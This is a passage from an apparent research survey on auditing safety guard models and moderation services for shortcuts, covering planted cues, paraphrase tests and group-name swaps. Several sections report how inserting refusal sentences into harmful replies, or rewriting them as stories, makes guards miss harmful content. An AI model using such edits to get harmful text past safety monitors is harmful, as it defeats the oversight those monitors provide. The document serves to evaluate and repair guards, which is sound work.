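√[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

| Method | R before | R with "peach" | Inversion before | Inversion with "peach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
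| SHAP | 7.4% | 46.0% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| LIME | 3.2% | 5.4% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.9% | 20.1% | 62.3% | 68.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that all these methods suffer from inversion and that irrelevant cues make it worse. The formulas don't support the first conclusion. In a sentence with neither fruit, removing any single word should leave the output almost unchanged, so F is close to zero even for a perfect explanation. The same is true of a sentence with both fruits, because either one is enough on its own. When F and R are both zero, the inversion score is 71%, so starting values of around 60% are not evidence of bad explanations.

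R is also hard to interpret. If removing "apple" lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.05, a correct score for "apple" should fall too, which raises R. The paper states in one place that a higher R means less inversion, but under its formula a higher R means more.

SHAP's large increase in R may reflect what the classifier really relies on. BERT-style models represent related words similarly, so a classifier trained on "apple" and "banana" may also react to "peach". Adding "peach" to sentences with neither keyword would show whether it does. Tan and colleagues also don't report how well the scores matched the true keywords in the text experiment. In their experiments on tables of numbers, where they did measure this, the match fell by only 3.5 to 5.4 points and stayed above 81%.

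The design is still worth using as a control. An auditor can add a word to only the flagged test texts, confirm by direct edits that the word doesn't affect the classifier's output, and then check that the word's score is near zero. Conditional Shapley values estimated from those texts would fail this test, because they give credit to any word that correlates with the verdict.

### Agreement with the words people mark

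Many researchers grade explanations by comparing them with the words that people consider harmful, as in the LIME-LLM test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses a version of this method for LEG, a small guard model that labels a prompt and marks the words that make it unsafe.

Most of their word labels come from GPT-4o-mini. They asked it why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe, so one of the two questions always assumed the wrong verdict. If it gave the correct verdict both times, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. A human expert marked 50 prompts from each of three test sets and agreed moderately with these labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55).

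On AEGIS2.0, a set of prompts, the largest LEG model matched the labels with an F1 of 79.6, against 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. But LEG had trained on labels made in the same way, while SHAP and LIME were explaining a different classifier, which had been trained only to give verdicts. The low scores for SHAP and LIME could mean that they explained that classifier badly, or that it relied on words other than the labeled ones.

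An invented example shows how far agreement and reliance can diverge. Suppose a guard has learned that harmful prompts tend to start with "Explain":

| Prompt | Harm score |
|---|---|
| "Explain how to steal a car" | 0.93 |
| "Explain how to wash a car" | 0.91 |
| "Show me how to steal a car" | 0.12 |

Replacing "steal" lowers the guard's score by 0.02, and replacing "Explain" lowers it by 0.81, so the guard relies far more on "Explain". People would mark "steal" as the important word. Scoring explanations by their F1 against people's marks would therefore give a perfect score to one that wrongly highlights "steal" and zero to one that correctly highlights "Explain".

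LEG's design allows this kind of mismatch because one part of the model gives the verdict and another marks the words. Both parts use the same internal representation of the prompt, but the verdict need not depend on the marked words. Islam and Surdeanu therefore also masked the words that LEG marked most confidently. On AEGIS2.0, masking one word lowered the F1 of LEG's verdicts from 87.8 to 66.1, and masking three lowered it to 37.8. For the version trained and tested on WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered F1 only from 88.0 to 77.7.

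The drops suggest that the marked words matter, particularly on AEGIS2.0, but the test has no control that masks random words and no check on whether masking made a prompt harmless.

They also tested LEG on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?". The large model trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 22.0% of them, and the one trained on WildGuardMix flagged 1.6%. The first model had a slightly higher F1 score for marking words on AEGIS2.0 (79.6 versus 76.9), so agreement with the labels did not reveal that it overreacts to certain words far more often.

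### Weaker and more natural shortcuts

A method that misses a symbol that completely determines the label is unlikely to find subtler shortcuts. Finding the symbol is weaker evidence that the method works, because natural shortcuts rarely predict the label so reliably. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) make this criticism of earlier tests in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* and instead plant actors' names in film reviews, with one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The reviews still look ordinary, and swapping one name for the other is a realistic edit.

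They trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the planted names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "wrong" name in a test review lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. At 1%, the model misclassified every test review with the "wrong" name. An imperfect shortcut also lowered accuracy, by 4 points, when a name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and 80% of its appearances were in the matching class.

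Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether each method scored a planted name higher than a random name in the same review. Their own method, which traces the verdict through the model's attention, separated the two about as well as LIME, and both beat Integrated Gradients. Their method produced a wider gap between planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff when nobody knows which names are shortcuts. It also needs only one run of the model, against 3,000 for LIME, but it requires access to the model's internals.

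Shortcuts based on single names are still easy to highlight. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) also plants shortcuts in a text's style and in the concepts it mentions, with adjustable strength. Word scores may be little help with these, since a shortcut based on formal style could give every word a small score. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that standard explanation tools still do poorly at revealing complex shortcuts.

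When shortcuts occur naturally, researchers must first find out whether the classifier uses them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns and kept those that correlated with a label. Another model edited the patterns out, a third checked that the meaning was preserved, and the researchers measured the change in the classifier's output. On a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On film reviews, they found patterns that correlated with the label but none that the classifier used. These results come from edits, so they can't independently check edit-based methods as a planted shortcut can.

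Planted symbols could also make infilling, which Bastings and colleagues did not test, look more accurate than it is. Infilling tends to give predictable words low scores, but this would never show up in a test with planted symbols, because no language model would predict "#0". Planting a word inside a stock phrase would be a fairer test.

An auditor can't plant shortcuts in a hosted moderation service, and the reversal between BERT and the LSTM suggests that a method that works on one kind of model may not work on another. For a guard model with downloadable weights, an auditor could train a copy with a few weak, realistic shortcuts and see which methods detect them. The copy may rely on different features than the original does, but it has the same architecture.

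## Controlled edits to the inputs of current guard models

Nobody plants shortcuts in the guard models that companies release, so an auditor who wants to test for a particular shortcut has to guess which ones a guard may have learned. Some researchers guessed from the training data that guards rely on refusal sentences or certain keywords. Others paraphrased the text without guessing at a shortcut. The reported flip rates are hard to compare because the researchers count different events and divide by different totals.

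### Refusals in the training data

Feng and colleagues suspected refusals because of the labels in two training sets. These are their counts for replies to harmful prompts:

| Type of reply | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labeled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labeled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

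Labeling every refusal unharmful and every other reply harmful would be correct for 89% of these replies in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. A guard can therefore match most of these training labels by learning to recognize refusals.

The zero partly results from how the data were made. *WildGuard* describes how its developers told language models either to refuse or to comply with each prompt, then had GPT-4 label the replies and recategorized those that didn't match. This favors replies that clearly do one or the other. The developers also had GPT-4 write compliant replies with caveats and warnings, but mostly to harmless prompts.

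Feng and colleagues counted replies labeled as refusals, not replies that contain a refusal sentence. Under many labeling rules, a reply that refuses and then helps is not labeled a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) does the same for hedged replies that are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. If GPT-4 applied a similar rule, some of the 8,341 harmful replies in WildGuardMix may contain a refusal sentence, and a text search would show how many.

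### Refusal sentences compared with neutral sentences

Feng and colleagues then tested nine guards from six families on 282 harmful replies from WildGuard's test set. They prefixed each reply with a plain refusal, an apology with a refusal, or a greeting with a refusal. As controls, they inserted a sentence that announces the requested information, one that mentions safety considerations, or an unrelated fact. They counted a reply as flipped if at least one of the three sentences changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful".

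The last column below is calculated from their results. The two Nvidia Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it.

| Guard | Caught before the edit | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control | Refusal flips as a share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% | 29% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% | 21% |
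| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% | 7% |
| Nemotron 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% | 8% |
| Nemotron 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% | 8% |

The published flip rates use all harmful replies as the denominator, including those the guard had already missed, which cannot flip. WildGuard caught about 190 of the 282 replies, and the refusals flipped its verdict on about 106 of those, or 56%. This rate shows how fragile the guard's correct verdicts are, while the published 37.72% measures how much additional harmful text gets through.

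The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. On a second test set, from Aegis2, adding a refusal to the end of the reply flipped WildGuard's verdict on 59.39% of all harmful replies and Llama Guard 3 1B's on 39.09%. But WildGuard had caught 84.77% of those replies before the edit, and Llama Guard 3 1B only 48.73%. As a share of the replies each model had caught, the flip rates are 70% for WildGuard and 80% for Llama Guard 3 1B.

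The controls matter most for the guards with low flip rates. For Nemotron 8B, refusals flipped 5.57% of replies and neutral sentences flipped 5.28%, so most of its flips may come from inserting any text at all. Nemotron 4B is less clear. Each refusal on its own flipped between 3.09% and 3.80% of replies, and each control flipped between 1.42% and 1.77%. This suggests a small refusal effect, but the difference is only about five or six replies.

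The control sentences are also not equally neutral. Announcing the requested information makes a reply look more compliant, and this sentence never flipped a verdict from WildGuard or Qwen3Guard 8B. The mention of safety flipped Qwen3Guard 8B's verdict on 3.90% of replies, while the unrelated fact flipped it on 0.71%. A guard may treat a mention of safety as a sign of a cautious reply, which is close to the feature under study. If the unrelated fact is used as the only control, Qwen3Guard 8B seems to rely on refusals a little, since two of the three refusals flipped its verdict on more than 4% of replies.

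Feng and colleagues inserted refusals at the start, middle and end of replies, but used controls only at the start. WildGuard's flip rate on the Aegis2 test set was between 54% and 60% at all three positions, which a neutral sentence would be unlikely to cause. Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on 23.86% of the same replies when the refusal came last, and it is harder to say how much of that a neutral sentence would have caused.

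Another check inserted parts of a refusal into the replies given to WildGuard. The closing words alone, without the negation, flipped no verdicts. A short statement of inability flipped 4.63%, and the complete plain refusal flipped 21.35%. An apology alone flipped 7.12%, while an apology with a full refusal flipped 37.72%. WildGuard's verdicts therefore seem to depend more on how completely the sentence expresses a refusal than on any one word in it.

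Misclassifying the whole reply as a refusal may explain some of WildGuard's flips, but not all. Five of the guards separately classify whether the reply is a refusal. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, its refusal verdict also changed from compliance to refusal 61.6% of the time, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

These flip rates are worst cases over three attempts, and they can rise with more attempts. GuardReasoner 1B flipped on 9.96% of replies with one refusal sentence, 21.71% with three and 28.11% with six. WildGuard's flip rate hardly changed after the second sentence. In the three model families with two sizes, the smaller model was usually more sensitive, by 6 to 7 points on average.

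Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had found a similar effect in general-purpose language models used as safety judges. They showed 11 judges a reply and a copy of it with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct answer was a tie. Nine judges preferred the version with the apology, by a net 39 to 97 percentage points, while one of the others, Command R, preferred the version without it by 49 points. Adding an offer of further help at the end had a much smaller effect, so politeness alone does not explain the preference. When the two replies came from different models, as in a more ordinary test, an apology changed a model's win rate by at most 15 points. Nearly identical pairs are therefore good for detecting that a judge relies on apologies, but they exaggerate how much apologies affect real comparisons.

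### A repair without retraining

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from seven of the guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models. They searched each guard for a small set of attention heads and neurons (internal components of the network) that produced the flips, using up to 300 training replies that a refusal had flipped. They also used 150 ordinary examples to help preserve the guard's normal behavior. They then permanently switched those components off.

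The average flip rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% for refusals at the start, from 7.66% to 2.28% for those in the middle, and from 12.17% to 2.82% for those at the end, although the search had used only refusals at the start. Average F1 on unedited replies barely changed, from 75.26 to 74.96.

Part of the improvement may come from the guards flagging more text of every kind. The share of harmful replies they caught rose from 71.63% to 76.70% on average. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the flip rate fell from 18.09% to 0.35%, but the share of its flags that were correct also fell, from about 70% to 56%, as calculated from its F1 and detection rate. The average flip rate after the repair is lower than the 4.2% that the neutral sentences caused in these seven guards before it, so the repair probably made the guards less sensitive to inserted text in general. Testing the repaired guards with the same neutral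 sentences would show how much of the change was specific to refusals.

### What the training data can and cannot explain

The label counts predicted the results fairly well. The three guards known to have trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train were among the four most sensitive to edits at the start of replies. But the counts did not predict the size of the effect. GuardReasoner 8B was much less sensitive than WildGuard despite similar counts.

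The Nemotron guards are harder to explain. Feng and colleagues suggest that the variety among Aegis2's 5,200 synthetic safe replies protects the guards trained on it. But Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) write in *Aegis2.0* that they added these replies because the original data had too few refusals, and that a refusal should be labeled safe. Aegis2 may therefore link refusals to the safe label as strongly as WildGuardMix does, but Feng and colleagues did not count its labels.

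Variety could still be the reason, since a guard that has seen many ways of declining may depend less on stock phrases. The guards also differ in their underlying models, and Nemotron 4B learned from written reasoning as well as labels. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same model on each dataset and repeat the test.

### Whether the edited replies are realistic

Harmful replies that contain a refusal are rare in training data but realistic, since chatbots sometimes decline and then partly comply. The labeling rules above exist because annotators come across such replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how language models refuse, the models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. Partial compliance doesn't always include a refusal sentence, so the 4% only roughly indicates how common these replies are.

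Feng and colleagues put a flat refusal next to a complete harmful answer, with nothing to connect them. This is less natural than most replies of this type, since a chatbot that declines and then helps will often write a transition and may leave out some of the harmful detail. The edit keeps the harmful content exactly the same, so it cleanly measures the effect of adding a refusal. But because the edited replies are artificial, 37.72% is not an estimate of how often WildGuard misses mixed replies in use. To estimate that, an auditor would need to collect mixed replies that chatbots actually wrote, have people label them and count the misses.

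### Keywords and strings of words

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, also started from training data, but looked at single words in prompts. They scored how strongly each word w goes with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies how often a word and a label occur together by how much the word raises the probability of the label.

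As an example with invented figures, suppose half the training text is harmful. If "write" occurs with the harmful label at a rate of 0.01, and 80% of its uses are in harmful prompts, its score is 0.01 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.0047. If "sabotage" occurs only in harmful prompts but at a rate of 0.0002, its score is 0.0002 × log(1/0.5) = 0.00014. The measure is weighted strongly toward common words, so a high score does not mean that a word sounds dangerous.

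In WildGuard's training data, harmful prompts are often commands and safe ones are often questions. The words most associated with harmful prompts include "write", "generate" and "create", along with "the" and "of". Those most associated with safe prompts include "what", "how" and the question mark.

To test whether guards use these words, Tasawong and colleagues strung together between 1 and 100 words drawn at random from the 100 most associated with harm. The strings make no request, so the correct label was safe. WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard from the team behind Aegis2, generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words increased, compared with strings of random words from the model's vocabulary. Adding safe-associated words to harmful prompts led the guards to flag fewer of them.

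People don't send chatbots lists of unconnected words, and a guard's output on such a list may depend on how it treats nonsense. The random strings partly control for this, because they are nonsense too. If a guard flags the word lists and the random strings at different rates, the choice of words must be affecting it. But the experiment can't measure how much the same words matter in a real prompt, where the rest of the sentence provides much stronger evidence.

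The random words are also not an ideal control. They are drawn from the model's vocabulary, which contains many rare words and word fragments, while the harm-associated words are common. Equally common words with no link to either label would be a closer match. A list that contains several violent words may warrant a flag under some policies, so "safe" is not always clearly the right label.

Results on ordinary prompts are more realistic, but they involve no edits. WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 98.4% on XSTest and 39.9% on OR-Bench. Safe-associated words made up 29.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, close to the 33.0% in WildGuard's training data, and 14.6% in OR-Bench. This difference fits the keyword explanation, but JailbreakBench had a lower share of these words than OR-Bench (3.7%) and a higher precision (68.8%). The test sets also differ in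 many other ways, including how many prompts are harmful.

### Subtracting the output on shuffled text

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to correct WildGuard's verdicts without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran WildGuard on the result and subtracted part of that output from the original:

corrected score = f(x) − α × λ × f(shuffled x)

Here f is the model's score before conversion to a probability, α is the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of the prompt's words associated with the label.

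Suppose scores above 0 count as harmful, α is 0.6 and λ is 0.7. "Write a poem mocking my cooking" scores 0.5, and its shuffled version scores 1.5. The corrected score is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.13, so the prompt is no longer flagged. A real threat that scores 3.0 and has the same shuffled score gets a corrected score of 2.37, so it stays flagged.

Correcting for harm-associated words at a strength of 0.6 raised WildGuard's average precision over six test sets from 69.2% to 72.7%. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flagged, fell from 93.6% to 90.9%. At full strength, precision rose to 75.0% and recall fell to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words lowered precision and raised recall, and at a strength of 0.6 it lowered average F1 from 79.6 to 78.4.

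Raising the threshold would also trade recall for precision, so the correction is useful only if it gives higher precision than a raised threshold at the same recall. The 1.2-point gain in F1 (from 79.6 to 80.8) is too small to assume that it does.

Shuffled prompts are as unrealistic as strings of keywords, and they have no control. A reader can often tell what a shuffled request was about, especially a short one, so WildGuard's output on it may reflect real evidence of harm as well as the shortcut. Subtracting that evidence would explain some of the lost recall. Tasawong and colleagues note that the correction does not help a model understand intent, and they recommend dealing with shortcuts during training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does this with paired safe and harmful training prompts, much as Alibaba did for Qwen3Guard.

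A more realistic test of whether guard models rely on the form of a request would rewrite commands as questions, and questions as commands, without changing the content of the request. If the models do rely on form, the two edits should move their verdicts in opposite directions.

### Paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether guards change their verdict on an answer when it is reworded without changing its meaning. It tested larger and smaller versions of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. The same model then paraphrased each answer several times and judged which paraphrases kept its meaning.

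Qwen was tested as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were rated at least 4, the threshold for having the same meaning. That share should be higher for paraphrases, because most of them probably meet the threshold, while only a quarter of the test pairs did.

Their figures allow a better estimate of how many accepted paraphrases are valid. Qwen accepted 57% of the pairs that met the standard. It also accepted 23% (100 of 434) of the pairs rated between 2.5 and 4, a relevant group because failed paraphrases are usually near misses. If 80% of its paraphrases were valid and it accepted valid and invalid ones at these rates, about 91% of the accepted ones would be valid.

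Even so, this is a worst-case measure, so a single bad paraphrase can make a reply count as flipped. If mistakes are independent and each reply has five paraphrases, 38% of the sets would contain at least one invalid paraphrase. In one published example, Llama Guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02 when "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country". Many people would also find the second sentence more hostile, so the lower score may be right.

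Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a reply a similar score, without using any new labels. The table shows flip rates before and after this training, split by the guard's verdict on the original reply. It also shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy across groups of replies, weighted by group size. For example, a group on which a guard is 90% confident but only 70% accurate has a gap of 0.20.

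| Guard | Originals rated unsafe | Originals rated safe | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.49% → 36.78% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.09% → 50.00% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.44% → 46.84% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.66% → 65.35% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.64% → 33.80% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 0.483 → 0.423 |
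| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.38% → 35.71% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 0.483 → 0.444 |

Before training, most "unsafe" verdicts changed for at least one paraphrase, while "safe" verdicts hardly ever did. One reason may be that Qwen toned down hostile replies when paraphrasing them. Another may be selection, because a reply that a guard rates safe in nearly every version still counts as a flipped unsafe original if the original happens to be the exception. The number of unsafe originals may also be small, since a flip rate of 59.09% could be 13 of 22.

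The training made "unsafe" verdicts more stable for all six guards but "safe" verdicts less stable for five of them. Safe originals seem to far outnumber unsafe ones, so the total number of flips may have risen for some guards.

Pinneri and Louizos report that variability fell by about 58%. To get this figure, they sorted replies into three groups by the guard's confidence and averaged the three flip rates without weighting them by group size. This average can fall even when no verdict changes. Temperature scaling divides a guard's log-odds by a constant, which can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. In their own experiment, it still lowered the average flip rate of ShieldGemma 9B from 29.82% to 1.07%, because it moved replies between confidence groups.

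After the training, calibration error fell by 28% to 35% for the two Llama Guard models and by less for ShieldGemma, but it rose for both Granite Guardian models, which started out much better calibrated. So consistent verdicts do not guarantee well-calibrated confidence. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labeled replies rose by about 1 to 3 percentage points for five guards and stayed about the same for the sixth. This is better evidence that the training helped than the calibration results are.

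In a smaller experiment, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People then labelled the rewrites, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful replies in their original form and 12% when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies when they were rewritten as stories, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%.

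Ten percentage points is only five replies here, but the human labels make it much more likely that these changed verdicts are errors. Bullet-point versions made by the same rewriting process hardly affected any of the guards, so the story form is a more likely cause of the changes than rewriting in general. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) likewise found that four guards flagged requests more often the more bluntly they were worded, with the intent held fixed.

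### Associations, placebos and repeated runs

An association between an input feature and a guard's verdicts can be as misleading as one in the guard's training data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied guards that check an AI agent's next action before it runs. In one of their datasets, a tag marks text that an attacker has inserted into the agent's material. Many of the agent's next actions are safe even when the tag is present. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74.45% of safe actions when the tag appeared in the agent's history and 0.37% when it did not.

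They then renamed the tag in 64 cases, half of them safe, and ran each version three times because a hosted model can give different answers to the same input. A placebo edit changed only the spacing of the input. Renaming the tag lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.33 percentage points and the placebo lowered it by 1.56, a difference of 6.77 points. For another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the association was 10.48 points, but the effect of renaming the tag was zero.

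These effects are far smaller than the associations, but the experiment measures only reliance on the tag's name. The new tag still marked the text as coming from an untrusted outside source, and did so more explicitly. Haiku could rely heavily on the presence of a warning, whatever it is called, and this edit would not reveal it. Removing the tag would test that, but it would also remove information that a good guard should use.

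The suitable control depends on the feature being tested. An inserted refusal can be compared with another inserted sentence, and a renamed tag with a change in layout. A paraphrase changes all the wording at once, so no neutral sentence can serve as its control. An auditor can instead run the unedited text several times to measure random variation, and have people label a sample of the paraphrases.

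## Audits of deployed moderation services

A company that sells moderation as a hosted service keeps the model on its own servers, so an auditor can only send text and observe the result. The result may be a set of scores, a flag or, on some platforms, only whether the message appeared.

### Working with queries and scores alone

Without the model's weights, an auditor can't compute gradients or retrain a copy, so the audit is limited by how many edited texts the service will accept. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann and colleagues) lists limits from 1 query a second for Perspective to 25 for OpenAI's service. Both were free, while Microsoft charged $0.40 per thousand calls, or $400 for a million edited texts. SHAP needs many altered copies of each text, and running it took two weeks of continuous requests on Perspective and on Microsoft's service. At one query a second, all the group-name swaps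 in the same audit would take less than a day.

Auditors also have to decide which of a service's outputs count, because most services return a score for each of several categories. Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. The f in their reliance measurements therefore depends on these choices as well as on the service.

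Some companies don't publish the score threshold above which their moderation services flag a text, but an auditor can find it if the service returns both a score and a flag. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared scores and flags over many texts and inferred a threshold of 0.629 for Mistral's moderation service and about 0.40 for OpenAI's.

Hosted models can also change without notice, as Perspective's did when Jigsaw retrained it. If a model changes after the auditor has scored the original texts but before the edited ones, any resulting difference in scores will look like reliance on the edited feature. Sending each original and its edited version one after the other avoids most of this problem, and rescoring a fixed set of texts at the end would reveal a change during the audit. Hartmann and colleagues ran their error-rate and swap tests in spring 2024 and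 again that summer, with consistent results.

The law does little to help auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the Act does not cover outside suppliers such as Jigsaw.

### How group-name swaps work

The most common edit in these audits replaces the name of one group with another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call their standard *counterfactual token fairness*. A classifier meets it if

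|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every swapped version x′, where ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. To measure how far a classifier falls short, the auditor

1. makes a list of identity terms;
2. collects texts that contain at least one of them;
3. replaces the term in each text with every other term on the list, one at a time;
4. scores all the versions and computes the gap for each text,

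Gap(x) = average over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

and then averages the gaps over all the texts. This is the reliance formula from the theory section, with q giving equal probability to every other term on the list.

In one of their examples, a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. With "Muslim" in place of "gay" the score was 0.46, with "Jewish" 0.28, with "Christian" 0.04 and with "straight" 0.02. The four differences average 0.78. The same calculation starting from "Some people are straight" gives 0.42, although 0.02 is a sensible score for that sentence. The absolute value hides which version the classifier got wrong, so Hartmann and colleagues use a signed difference instead:

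CTF score = f(text naming the dominant group) − f(text naming the marginalized group)

A negative value means that the marginalized group's name raises the score.

A classifier can have a gap of zero and still treat identity terms badly, because swaps only detect differences between group names. Garg and colleagues also trained a version that received the same placeholder for every identity term on its list, so its gap for those terms was zero by design. It scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, which would flag them at a threshold of 0.5. "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16, because "Christian" was not on the list.

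Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped the names of people rather than groups. They took 1,000 comments from each of four sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. They summarize the results in four ways:

- *ScoreSens* of a name n = average over texts of [f(x with n) − f(x)]
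- *ScoreDev* = average over texts of the standard deviation of f(x with n) across names
- *ScoreRange* = average over texts of the highest f(x with n) minus the lowest
- *LabelDist* = average over names of 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of comments that the classifier flags when they contain the pronoun, and B is the set it flags when they contain the name. The toxicity classifier tested gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, with two other singers in between, so the range for this sentence is 0.21. On real comments, the average range was just over 0.10 and the average standard deviation was about 0.02. The range can only grow as the auditor adds names, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical effect.

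LabelDist, which is easy to mistake for a flip rate, was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. In an invented example, a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 comments with the pronoun and 105 with the name, and 90 comments are flagged both times. LabelDist is 1 − 90/115 = 0.22, but only 25 of the 1,000 verdicts change, a flip rate of 2.5%.

### Swaps that change the correct verdict

Some swaps should change the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing someone to Hitler is not the same as comparing them to Gandhi. Garg and colleagues call pairs whose scores should differ *asymmetric counterfactuals*, and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", only the first of which people use as an insult.

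In one such pair from the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, the original sentence claims that Jews run the government, and the altered version claims that Christians do. Only the original repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a good hate speech classifier should score it higher. Under the signed formula, that difference would count as bias.

Garg and colleagues deal with this by analyzing harmless comments separately, because a harmless remark about one group usually stays harmless when it names another, with exceptions such as changing "black power" to "white power". Their results suggest that the separation matters. Their basic classifier had an average gap of 0.140 on harmless real comments and 0.241 on toxic ones. In sentences made from templates, where swapping the group should never change whether the sentence is toxic, the gap was larger for harmless sentences (0.180) than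 for toxic ones (0.061). An insult already pushes the score close to 1, so the identity term can't raise it much further. The larger gap on real toxic comments is therefore probably due in part to comments that are toxic because of the group they attack.

Forcing the gap to zero can make a classifier worse. Garg and colleagues almost eliminated the gap by training a classifier with a strong penalty for scoring swapped pairs differently. On toxic comments with identity terms, this classifier missed 83 that the basic classifier caught and caught 20 that the basic classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterparts, compared with none of the 20.

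Other swaps fail for simpler reasons. Turning "Christians go to church" into a sentence about Jews requires changing "church" as well as "Christians". Some of the 34 pairs that Hartmann and colleagues treat as neutral also mix categories. Replacing "trans" with "straight" exchanges a gender identity for a sexual orientation, and replacing "arabic" with "christian" exchanges a language for a religion. Having people label the original and swapped versions of a sample of sentences would show how often the swap changes the correct verdict.

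### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues audited services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective. They first measured error rates on unedited text. The table shows results for two of the four datasets: Civil Comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a set of social media posts in which the hate is often implied.

| Service | Civil Comments, false positives | False negatives | SBIC, false positives | False negatives |
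|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Amazon's low error rates on Civil Comments may not carry over to other text, because Amazon may have trained its model on this data. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer raise this suspicion in *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier workshop version of the audit.

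Error rates like these don't show what a service relies on. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. The cause could be the word "Jewish" or something else in the statements.

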